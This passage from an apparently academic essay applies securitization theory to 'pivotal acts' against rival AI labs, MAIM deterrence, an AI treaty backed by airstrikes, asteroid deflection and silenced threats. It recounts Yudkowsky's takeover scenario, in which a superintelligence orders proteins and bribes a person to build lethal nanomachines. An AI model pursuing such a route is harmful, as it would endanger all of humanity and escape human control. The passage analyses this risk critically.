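Yudkowsky set out the idea on Arbital, a reference website he helped create. *Pivotal act* defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He asks readers not to stretch the definition. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market doesn't qualify, because AI laboratories would carry on as before. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. A card that slows the dealing by 1% makes no real difference, while a joker that keeps any ace from ever appearing would decide the outcome, though not necessarily for the better.

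Some pivotal acts wouldn't involve attacking anybody. In one of the entry's examples, an AI system scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passes outside. The entry also lists preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily and with "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage". Most of the controversy concerns acts of prevention, which would change the strategic situation so much that no one could later build a catastrophic AI system.

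*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, gives "burn all GPUs" as an example of a pivotal act. GPUs are the chips used to train and run AI models. Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate burning them, because sending tiny machines to hunt down every processor on Earth would be needlessly difficult to make safe. He uses the example because it slightly overstates how powerful a pivotal act would have to be. He adds that if burning the chips were the smallest act that would work, it would be the correct answer and he couldn't deny advocating it, so he isn't rejecting the idea of stopping other groups by force.

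He doesn't offer a real plan in its place. The pivotal acts he knows of are all outside the Overton window, the range of ideas the public will take seriously, and he expects them all to stay there. Readers can therefore judge only an unnamed act of roughly that power.

According to the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people seem to have picked up the term from context without reading the definition. A commenter on the post would drop the term because it nudges people toward heroic actions, which are usually not how people make complex systems safer.

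### The case for stopping everyone else

The argument for a preventive pivotal act is that one superintelligence with the wrong goals is enough to kill everyone, several groups will soon be able to build one, and persuasion and law will be too slow to stop them all. On this argument, the first capable group must therefore stop the others.

Yudkowsky's evidence that one system is enough to kill everyone is mostly a scenario. A superintelligence with an internet connection emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes someone to mix the proteins. The mixture becomes a tiny factory, which makes machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at about the same moment. He concludes that developers have to get it right on the first dangerous attempt. He also points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after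 about a day of playing against itself. That is good evidence that AI can go beyond what people know, but Go has fixed rules, and winning it doesn't require building anything in the physical world.

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* objects that an AI system that suddenly killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. People run the power stations and chip factories, so a system that needed to keep running would have a reason to leave them alive, at least until machines could do their work. This makes a sudden massacre less likely, but it doesn't make the system safe. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport doubts that superintelligence is coming at all, but he still wants someone to intervene against the laboratories that pursue it.

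*AGI Ruin* predicts that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five other groups will be able to do it too. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups could do it. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents is a small sign that capability spreads. But the figures are guesses. A laboratory that used AI to speed up its research might pull further ahead, which would leave more time for a law or a treaty.

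Events in 2026 support both sides of the argument about persuasion. The White House's refusal to accept global governance of AI supports Yudkowsky's pessimism. But his standard example of a group nobody could persuade was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he counted among people who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". Four years later the chief scientist of Meta AI, part of the same company, signed the employees' letter about pacing frontier AI development. Opinion inside the industry moved further than a reader of *AGI Ruin* would expect, although one signature isn't company policy.

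The last step of the argument doesn't necessarily follow from the others, because a leading laboratory might protect people without attacking its rivals. One reader, who later withdrew the comment, suggested the laboratory could develop vaccines against engineered viruses and threaten to shut down only those AI systems that tried to harm many people. Yudkowsky thinks such milder measures would leave the next careless project running. In his view there are no "pivotal weak acts", because any system powerful enough to stop everyone else is powerful enough to be dangerous itself.

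That claim also makes the plan much harder to carry out. The laboratory would have to trust a new kind of machine with an exceptionally dangerous job, and Yudkowsky doesn't think developers are on course to make such a machine safe. The laboratory would also have to reach nearly all its targets. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, probably destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges, even though it attacked a single kind of equipment that the worm's makers had studied closely.

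Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AI system that could perform a pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A 50% chance of a billion deaths is 500 million expected deaths. That risk is worth taking if everyone will almost certainly die otherwise, as he believes. But if the chance of extinction is 5%, doing nothing means 400 million expected deaths among people now alive, and the pivotal act is more dangerous. Someone who is less sure than he is of the earlier steps in his argument can therefore reject the act without making a mistake about ethics.

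### An extraordinary measure without permission

Suppose a laboratory of 200 people has such a system. On Tuesday night the laboratory uses it to disable the processors in every other AI datacenter in the world, including some that hospitals and weather services rent. On Wednesday the director publishes a statement saying that another company would have destroyed humanity within the year.

The laboratory is the securitizing actor, and the referent object is humanity. The threat is any superintelligence that somebody else might build, so most of the targets have done nothing wrong, and many had no intention of building one. The extraordinary measure is destroying other people's property. But the case has no audience, because people outside the laboratory first heard the director's claim after it had destroyed the processors, when they could no longer refuse. The House of Commons, by contrast,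 could have refused Blair even with an army waiting in the Gulf.

The secrecy would be hard to avoid. If the public would reject any act powerful enough to work, as Yudkowsky expects, a laboratory that asked the public for permission would be refused and would have warned its targets.

By the Copenhagen School's standard, this is not securitization, because the director makes no securitizing move until Wednesday, after she has acted. By then, acceptance can only excuse what she did, not authorize it. People might decide that she was right, and prosecutors might not charge her, but if people decide that she was wrong, the hospitals still won't get their processors back.

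The engineers inside the laboratory are an audience of sorts, because the director needs their cooperation and any of them could refuse or warn outsiders. But while 200 employees can help the director carry out the plan, they have no authority to suspend the property rights of people in other countries.

Floyd, who doesn't require an audience's consent, could count the director's act as a securitization, and even a just one if it met her criteria. For the Copenhagen School, the laboratory has taken an extraordinary measure without securitizing anything. That answer is more useful here because it distinguishes a government that asked for permission from a laboratory that never did.

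The director may still be right about the danger. A warning that asks for extraordinary measures is a securitizing move whether or not it is true, and someone can give a true warning without having the right to act on it. If the other company's system would have killed everyone, the director saved eight billion people without anyone's permission. To show that she was mistaken about the danger, a critic has to dispute her evidence about the system.

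### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, one of the two researchers who proposed existential safety systems, agrees in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that AGI could cause human extinction and that some project will probably build an unsafe version if the world allows it. But he denies that the first group to build AGI should therefore attack the rest. Much of his case concerns what happens while a laboratory only intends to attack.

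A laboratory planning a pivotal act has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and other institutions will be reluctant to work with it. As the staff grows, colleagues will start to suspect that any newcomer who disagrees is planning to defect. If the team gets the technology it wants, it will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can shut it down or prepare a defense.

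A plan to stop reckless competitors could make them more reckless if it leaked. Suppose a rival learns from a new hire that the laboratory means to destroy its hardware as soon as it can. The rival had planned a year of safety tests, but it now has good reason to skip half of them, because it will lose its hardware if it finishes second. Its staff may also fear for their own safety, since an attack on a building full of machines could go wrong and hurt them.

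Critch had no example of a laboratory that had tried this, so his account of the consequences is a prediction. He wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the philosophy, although he had met at least a dozen people who defended it in earnest.

He would like humanity to develop devices that disable hardware with electromagnetic pulses, for emergencies such as an AI system loose on the internet. But he objects to AI companies planning to build them. Before a company reaches AGI, he argues, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation, so that no company has to do all the work or make all the judgments.

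One commenter answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favor a pivotal act mostly assume that they can't persuade the United Nations to care, so telling them that the job belongs to the UN gives them nothing to do. Another commenter saw a trade-off between technical ability and political support. Either would be enough on its own if it were unlimited, but any realistic plan will need some of both.

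Critch later suggested that many companies and states could each carry out part of the change, for example by designing the pulse devices in one place and installing them elsewhere. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He said somebody would still have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused. He challenged Critch to start by getting governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, which ought to be far easier.

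Yudkowsky is right that a cooperative plan can involve a lot of force. But a country that refused inspections under Critch's plan could know the rule beforehand and argue against it, unlike the targets in the laboratory case.

Critch originally wrote of "legitimate" regulatory efforts. A reader complained that officials use the word to attack anything they dislike, and Critch replaced it with a phrase about "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is better because it describes what a laboratory acting alone would lack.

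### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang gave the job of stopping rivals to states. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), the paper argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage, and that it would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project. The paper proposed turning such threats into a stable system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack.

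Each government would watch the other's projects and make clear what it would not tolerate. If one pressed on anyway, the other could secretly sabotage its training runs, then openly attack its computers and, as a last resort, strike its datacenters. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), one attraction of mutual deterrence is that it slows both rivals down, whereas a race speeds them up.

MAIM gives states a role again, but not quite as an audience in the Copenhagen School's sense. A government can be deterred by a threat it considers outrageous, as long as it believes the other side will carry it out. The referent object also changes, since each government acts for its own survival rather than humanity's. Still, the target is warned in time to respond, which is a large improvement on a laboratory acting without warning.

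The critics mostly doubt that the threat would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes, since satellites can't photograph an improved algorithm as they can a missile silo. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of them later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the proposal's basic threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

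*Against racing to AGI* describes how the system could decay. If AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, governments will have only missiles left to threaten with. Every warning then risks a war, and a government that doubts the other would attack may ignore its warning.

*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Whether that is true depends on the prize and on the chance of getting caught. Say that a government values winning the race at 100 and rates the loss from sabotage at 50. If *p* is the chance that a secret project escapes detection, the project is worth

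100 × *p* − 50 × (1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is more than one in three. Good intelligence agencies could keep the chance below that, and restraint would then be stable. If a project could hide its last few months, it would not be.

The calculation also assumes that the winner survives. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination among the proposal's main points. A government that expected its own superintelligence to kill everyone would see winning as a disaster and wouldn't need deterring. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related case against racing in "The Manhattan Trap", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. They use game theory to argue that a race would defeat its own purpose by raising the risks of war between great powers and of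 losing control of the AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer the general complaint that MAIM is dangerous by arguing that, if governments are going to threaten one another's AI projects anyway, an agreed set of warnings is better than improvised sabotage. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing might help, since a government that can ask about a strange event has less reason to assume the worst. But it doesn't require either side to limit what it builds.

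### A treaty with airstrikes behind it

Yudkowsky now argues for a treaty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Governments would put the most advanced AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024 unmonitored, and they would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI. *AGI Ruin* had already given the reason for restricting research, which is that restraint by powerful groups only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

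MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes a treaty whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would let each government judge when a rival had gone too far, whereas a treaty could set the limit in advance and apply it to everyone, including the governments that wrote it.

Among these proposals, the treaty comes closest to securitization as the Copenhagen School describes it. Someone tells governments that humanity is in danger, they debate the claim, and those that ratify the treaty accept both the threat and the measures. Arbital lists a similar arrangement, a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for "dangerous" technologies, as a borderline case of a pivotal act. The quotation marks are Arbital's, and the entry doesn't say who would define the word.

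A limit on chips looks more exact, but it would have to fall as AI training became more efficient. If researchers made training four times as efficient despite the ban, two chips could do the work of eight, and inspectors would have to lower the limit or let some dangerous projects through. After another such improvement, a single chip would be too many, and the treaty would cover people who own one for games or medical imaging. MIRI acknowledges that the approach depends on outsiders being able to detect and interrupt progress at some level before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. If no such level exists, neither a treaty nor MAIM can work.

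The treaty also has a smaller version of the missing-audience problem. A country that never signed has not accepted that its datacenter endangers humanity, and the members would bomb the datacenter anyway. Its government would at least have known the rule and could have negotiated over it, and the pilots would answer to governments that had voted for the treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that enough, because a datacenter that can end the world threatens the members as much as the country that owns it. A government that doesn't believe them will see the strike as an unprovoked attack, and if it has nuclear weapons, it may retaliate.

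The United States and China are the countries most likely to build a superintelligence and the hardest to bomb, so enforcement would depend mostly on their consent. The members could safely use an airstrike only against a weak country, which is unlikely to have the kind of datacenter they fear. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep talking.

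## Asteroid defense and the deflection dilemma

Asteroid defense probably has the clearest target of any civilizational defense system that people have built or proposed. Astronomers can often calculate where an asteroid will be decades from now. An asteroid also has no government or rights, whereas a treaty that threatens airstrikes on a datacenter has to deal with the government whose datacenter it would bomb. People still disagree about whether to build the means of moving asteroids before they need it, and about who should bear the risk if a mission goes wrong.

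### Making an asteroid early or late

Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second, so it covers its own width in roughly seven minutes. Engineers can therefore prevent a collision by changing an asteroid's speed slightly, years ahead, so that it crosses Earth's path a few minutes early or late.

Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, give a rule of thumb for the size of the push. To shift an asteroid's closest approach by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometers, its speed has to change by about

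Δ*v* = 3.5 / *T* centimeters per second,

where *T* is the number of years between the push and the closest approach. Ten years ahead, 3.5 millimeters per second is enough. Six months ahead, it takes 7 centimeters per second, which is twenty times as much.

The simplest method is to crash a spacecraft into the asteroid. NASA tried this in September 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), aiming at Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 meters across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. According to Byers and Boley, the spacecraft had a mass of 500 kilograms and a planned speed of about 6.6 kilometers per second, while Dimorphos has a mass of perhaps 5 billion kilograms. The spacecraft's momentum alone could therefore change the asteroid's speed by only about 0.7 millimeters per second. But the collision also blasted rock off the surface, and the recoil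 added to the push.

NASA chose a double asteroid because telescopes on Earth can time how often the small one, Dimorphos, passes in front of the large one, Didymos. Dimorphos used to circle Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision shortened that by about 32 minutes. The test showed that the method works, but even a push of three millimeters per second would take more than ten years to move an asteroid's closest approach by one Earth radius.

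With less warning or a larger asteroid, governments would probably consider a nuclear explosion. A bomb that explodes just above the surface vaporizes rock, and the escaping vapor pushes the asteroid the other way, as exhaust pushes a rocket. Byers and Boley quote a 2007 NASA report that rated such explosions 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear methods it analyzed. Too strong a push could break the asteroid into pieces that still hit Earth.

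### The deflection dilemma

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push one toward it. This problem, the deflection dilemma, is usually associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, but *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, from the donor-advising nonprofit Founders Pledge, traces the worry to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.) An article in *Skeptic* retells Sagan's favorite illustration, in which the people of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve public health. Without the marsh to protect the city, their enemies were able to destroy it.

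In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) tried to compare the two dangers. They estimated that the impact of an asteroid about 1.5 kilometers wide would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people, and that such a catastrophe happens about once in 500,000 years. The chance in any century is therefore about one in 5,000. At 1.5 billion deaths per impact, the expected toll is 300,000 deaths a century.

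Suppose governments build a fleet of nuclear-armed spacecraft that would stop every such asteroid. The fleet would remove the 0.02% chance per century of a natural impact. But if there is a 0.1% chance per century that somebody uses it to cause an impact of similar size, the total danger is five times what it was, and expected deaths per century rise from 300,000 to 1.5 million. Even a fleet that works perfectly does net harm if misuse is more likely than the natural impacts it prevents.

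Even this is too generous to the fleet, because governments could wait and build it when they needed it. Sagan and Ostro expected astronomers to find most dangerous asteroids decades or centuries before impact, which would leave plenty of time. A standing fleet helps only with asteroids that arrive too soon for that. If *n* is the natural chance of a catastrophic impact, *u* the share of impacts that would come with too little warning, and *m* the chance of misuse, the fleet does net harm when

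*m* > *n* × *u*.

According to Byers and Boley, astronomers have already found well above 90% of kilometer-sized asteroids. If they know of 95% and none of those will hit Earth this century, *u* is about 5%. The fleet then removes a danger of only 0.001% per century, or one in 100,000.

Comets complicate this, because there may be only a few months' warning of one from the outer solar system. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger, so *u* could be several times larger. But they also thought that civilization could not afford a system able to stop such a comet, and that the system would create even less acceptable risks.

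### How likely is misuse?

Sagan and Ostro called the annual probability of misuse "unknown but probably much higher" than the natural risk, pointing out that people like Hitler and Stalin had come to power within living memory. That makes misuse conceivable, but they had no way to measure its probability, and several practical obstacles would make an attack difficult.

An attacker needs a suitable asteroid. In a chapter of *Hazards Due to Comets and Asteroids* (1994), Alan Harris, Greg Canavan and their co-authors calculated that about 60 megatons of explosions, only slightly more than the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, could steer an asteroid called 1991 OA into Earth in 2070. They estimated that about one of the roughly 100 large Earth-crossing asteroids then known would pass close enough to use in a given century. But they expected about 2,000 to exist, so a full catalog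 would offer about twenty opportunities a century. Astronomers have since found most of them through surveys that make a surprise impact less likely but also give an attacker more asteroids to choose from.

Aiming an asteroid at Earth is harder than deflecting one, as Founders Pledge stresses, because a defender can send it anywhere else. An asteroid passing at the Moon's distance is about sixty Earth radii away, so by the rule of thumb an attacker needs roughly sixty times the change in speed that a defender needs to shift an asteroid by one radius. Sagan and Ostro denied that the difference in technical effort amounted to orders of magnitude. They may be right, since a much more powerful bomb need not cost sixty times as much, but the attacker would also have to track and correct the asteroid's course very accurately.

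An asteroid is also a slow weapon. Founders Pledge quotes a RAND study that found an asteroid would take months, at best, to arrive after someone decided to use it. By then the quarrel that prompted the attack might be over, or the victim might have pushed the asteroid away again. An attack would probably be hard to hide, because it would take several explosions and other countries would probably be watching. Sagan and Ostro were less confident that it would be detected, because the explosions might take place 300 million kilometers away, hidden from Earth by the asteroid.

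Few attackers would need an asteroid. A nuclear-armed state already has faster weapons that can destroy a particular city, and a group that wants to kill everyone could more cheaply use a contagious disease. This seems the strongest objection to the dilemma, although a group might avoid the cost of building a deflection fleet by taking over one that governments had already paid for. Founders Pledge replies that a system designed to push asteroids away couldn't necessarily hit something as small as Earth, and that a hijacker would have to wait for a real deflection mission or a test.

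Harm could also be accidental. A keyhole is a small region of space near Earth where an asteroid passing through would have its orbit bent by Earth's gravity so that it hits Earth on a later visit. Byers and Boley worry that a badly managed mission to a harmless asteroid could knock it into a keyhole. They use Apophis, which is about 340 meters across, as their example because it will pass close to Earth in 2029, although they consider it a relatively safe asteroid to visit.

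Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that people have handled the risk from asteroids and comets better than any other existential risk. He thinks a self-inflicted impact is extremely unlikely, but that it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one, because natural impacts large enough to pose an existential risk are so rare.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), a book against expanding into space, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that asteroid bombardment becomes more plausible once people have settled other worlds. Settlers on Mars, for example, would have easier access to asteroids and might come to see all of Earth as an enemy. Founders Pledge answers that the settlers might just as easily take sides in Earth's existing conflicts, and would then have no reason to wreck the whole planet. Even so, a low estimate of misuse for this century isn't enough to justify a permanent fleet, because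 the natural risk will stay about the same for thousands of years while the chance of misuse could grow as Deudney describes.

Founders Pledge makes a good case for its main conclusion, that asteroid weapons are a poor use of a donor's money. It doesn't refute the deflection dilemma, because misuse could be very unlikely and still have a probability above one in 100,000 a century. But Sagan and Ostro's argument applies mainly to large asteroids. They estimate that objects a few tens of meters wide hit Earth about once every thousand years. Misusing one would do no more damage than a large nuclear weapon. A spacecraft that can move an asteroid 100 meters wide would barely affect one ten times as wide, which has about a thousand times the mass. Governments could therefore keep a few small impactors ready without giving anyone the power to end civilization.

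### Moving the danger to another country

Russell Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, pointed out a different problem with deflection, which would arise even if nobody misused it. Before astronomers know where an asteroid will hit, they can usually draw a narrow band across the globe, called a risk corridor, that contains every possible impact point. A push that makes the asteroid arrive earlier or later moves its impact point along such a band and, if the push is strong enough, off the edge of the planet. If the push is too weak, the asteroid hits somewhere else on the band.

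Suppose astronomers are certain that an asteroid will hit a Nigerian city and kill a million people. A deflection mission could move the impact point east toward India or west toward Colombia. In either direction, the mission has a 90% chance of making the asteroid miss and a 10% chance of falling short. Even if a failure would still kill a million people, the mission reduces the expected deaths from a million to 100,000. But some of those expected deaths would now be in a country that had been safe, and someone has to choose which country.

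Physics may limit the choice of which way to deflect an asteroid. Byers and Boley explain that it is usually much easier for a spacecraft to hit an asteroid from one direction than from the other. They describe a case in which the shortest way off the planet is a little over half an Earth radius, but the only practical push moves the asteroid more than one and a half radii the other way. That route takes longer to clear Earth and could put more countries at risk.

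These bands can be very long. For an exercise, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25* (2024) mapped one for an imaginary asteroid, running from the Barents Sea through Eastern Europe and Africa toward Antarctica. In the scenario of a 2019 exercise, five space agencies built and launched six spacecraft to save the area around Denver. Three reached the asteroid, and one collision broke off a 60-meter piece that destroyed New York. The players had been unable to agree on sending a nuclear device as a backup.

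If an attempt to deflect an asteroid causes damage in another country, the 1972 Liability Convention requires a state that launched the spacecraft to pay for it, even if nobody was careless. This gives governments a reason to be careful, but also a reason not to try, since the convention doesn't make a state pay for damage from an asteroid it left alone. No state could afford to pay for the damage from a large impact. The United Nations Security Council could waive liability beforehand, which would encourage deflection attempts but leave the newly endangered country with no claim to compensation.

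Nigeria's parliament could approve the mission unanimously, but the people with the best reason to refuse it would be in India or Colombia, and they are part of the audience only if somebody consults them.

### Who declares an asteroid dangerous

In 2013, the United Nations endorsed two international bodies that deal with asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories, space agencies and some skilled amateurs, who agree to share what they find. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) is made up of space agencies, including the American, European, Russian and Chinese agencies, and studies how to respond.

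IAWN issues a warning if an asteroid is wider than about 10 meters and has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Both bodies become involved if it is wider than 50 meters and has more than a 1% chance of hitting within the next 50 years, according to GPS Daily's *ESA Monitoring Potential Threat from Near Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. At 10%, governments are supposed to start planning measures on the ground, such as evacuation. Astronomers also use the Torino scale to explain the danger to the public. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do.

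None of this permits anyone to launch a weapon. A warning of a 1% chance of impact mainly leads astronomers to observe the asteroid more closely. Those observations break no rules and need no special approval, so the warning resembles Corry's riskification more than a securitizing move. SMPAG can recommend a mission, but governments decide whether to launch it.

Only the nuclear option would require extraordinary measures. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit around Earth or stationing them in space. It may not prohibit launching one directly at an asteroid, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bars its members from any nuclear explosion in space. The United States and Russia are members, while China is not. Byers and Boley think the Security Council could override the ban, as it could for a military threat. The Council used its emergency powers after a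 natural disaster when it sent more police to Haiti following the 2010 earthquake.

If a permanent member vetoed the mission, a state could act alone and later plead necessity, a defense in international law for breaking a rule when there is no other way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The state would have to show that the peril was real, and the defense would fail if its action seriously harmed another state's essential interest. Byers and Boley also point out that ordinary nuclear missiles are too slow to escape Earth's gravity. A government would need time to prepare a suitable rocket, and others could object in the meantime.

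### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The system faced its first public test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024. A month later, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of an impact at 1.3%. The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 meters wide, and at the larger end it could cause blast damage 50 kilometers away. The risk corridor ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. According to WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032*, this was the network's first such warning. The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale.

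IAWN said in the warning that the probability might rise to a few tens of percent before the asteroid faded from view, but would more likely fall below 1%. This forecast was reasonable, even if it sounds evasive, because better observations can raise the probability before they lower it. If the asteroid's possible positions form a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, with Earth somewhere on it, and every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1%. If better observations cut the line to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. When the line shrinks again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing, although the earlier estimates were right for the evidence available at the time.

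The actual impact probabilities followed this pattern. On 4 February, IAWN (2025) decided to issue another notice if the probability rose above 10% or fell below 1%. The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell below 1% by 21 February and was 0.004% by 23 February. The next day, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) stated that the asteroid posed no significant danger to Earth for the next century.

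In June 2025, astronomers still gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Debris from such an impact could have endangered satellites and astronauts, according to *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026). Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit got time on the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 and found it, though it was almost too faint to detect. Their observations show that it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometers and rule out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years. The latest measurements, in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), put its width at about 61 meters.

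Governments never had to decide whether to launch anything, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would handle Schweickart's problem. It does show that an alarm can end quickly when anyone is free to correct it. Similarly, in 1998 the astronomer Brian Marsden announced that an asteroid about a kilometer wide might hit Earth in 2028. Within a day, another astronomer found an eight-year-old photograph of the asteroid, and a new calculation using it ruled out the impact. Marsden was a leading authority on such warnings, but his critics could check his numbers without his permission.

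### Applying the asteroid rules to people and technologies

Astronomers corrected both alarms easily because the data were public. Observatories send their measurements to a central archive, and NASA, the European Space Agency and a third center separately calculated the risk from 2024 YR4. A government in the risk corridor that distrusted NASA could have hired an astronomer to repeat the calculations.

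Public data and independent calculation are much harder to arrange when the suspected threat is a person, a laboratory or a computer program than when it is an asteroid. Members of the British Parliament could not examine the secret sources behind the claims about Iraq's weapons. A company may treat the details of its AI model as trade secrets, and publishing a full account of a dangerous virus could help someone make it. Even with the same evidence, two honest intelligence services can reach opposite conclusions about what a foreign ruler intends, because intentions can't be calculated the way an orbit can.

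People also react to being watched. An asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on the threshold IAWN publishes, but a smuggler who knows that inspectors stop any order scoring above 80 can split a large order into several that score 60. The inspectors then have a reason to keep the threshold secret, which prevents honest customers from finding out why their orders are late. A false alarm also harms these customers, whereas weeks under suspicion did no harm to the asteroid 2024 YR4.

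Other parts of the asteroid system would be easier to copy. Governments can set a threshold before they know whom it will affect, and they can separate the body that issues warnings from the one that authorizes force. They can also require a public notice when a danger falls below the threshold, as IAWN does. For an asteroid, it is already clear which observations would justify that notice. Before an agency could promise such a notice for a laboratory, it would have to say what evidence would convince it that the laboratory was safe.

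## Whose threats are heard

A person whose own family or government threatens her may be in greater danger if she speaks about it. Wæver argued that security is a speech act, but researchers who look for declarations of threat will find none where the people most at risk are too afraid to make them.

### Dangers that speaking makes worse

*The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma and the Absence of Gender* (Hansen, 2000) is named after Hans Christian Andersen's mermaid, who gives up her voice to become human and then can't tell the prince that she saved his life. Hansen's main example is honor killings in Pakistan, in which relatives kill a woman they accuse of shaming the family. A woman who tells the police that her brothers mean to kill her has to make their accusation public, and publicity is a large part of what they consider shameful. Under the law of the time, a woman who reported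 a rape and couldn't prove it also risked prosecution for sex outside marriage.

In April 1999 Samia Sarwar, who wanted a divorce, agreed to meet her mother at her lawyer's office in Lahore. Her mother arrived with a gunman, who shot Sarwar dead. Pakistan's Senate later declined to pass a resolution condemning the murder.

Hansen calls this problem "security as silence", meaning that people in danger cannot say so, or would be in more danger if they did. She calls a related problem "subsuming security". The Copenhagen School mostly studies threats to large groups with a shared identity, such as nations and religions. A woman in Pakistan also belongs to a nation, a family and usually a religion. Officials can therefore treat her killing as a family matter, or foreign criticism of it as an attack on Islam, and the argument stops being about the danger to women.

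Governments can face the same pressure to keep quiet. In November 2021, South African scientists reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within about a day Britain and other countries began banning flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing. Pathogen surveillance networks rely on such reports, and a health minister who remembers the flight bans might wait a week before sending the next one.

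In *The Copenhagen School on Tour in Kyrgyzstan*, Claire Wilkinson (2007) doubted that the theory applies well outside the West. She argued that it takes Western ideas about state and society for granted, including the idea that people are free to speak. In March 2005, protests over parliamentary elections spread through Kyrgyzstan until crowds stormed the main government building and President Askar Akayev fled. Many Kyrgyz made their point by marching or occupying an office. Events also didn't follow the theory's order of declaration, acceptance and measures, because the three developed together and any of them could come first. Wæver's defenders could count occupying an office as a kind of speech act, but they would then need a way to distinguish occupations meant to declare a threat to survival from those about a disputed vote count.

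Silence is also hard to interpret. *How to do things with silence* objects that an approach like Hansen's leads analysts to read their own expectations into it. If nobody in a village mentions a threat, the villagers may be terrified, content, or tired of being interviewed. This warning is fair, but court files, hospital records and the accounts of women who have left the village can show whether the silence hides a danger.

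### Unable to speak, misunderstood or refused

*Can the subaltern securitize?* (Bertrand 2018) classifies the ways a declaration of threat can fail. Bertrand takes the term "subaltern" from the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak and uses it broadly for people at the bottom of a social order. The nurse from the port city, who knows as much about the fever as the health minister does, helps illustrate these categories.

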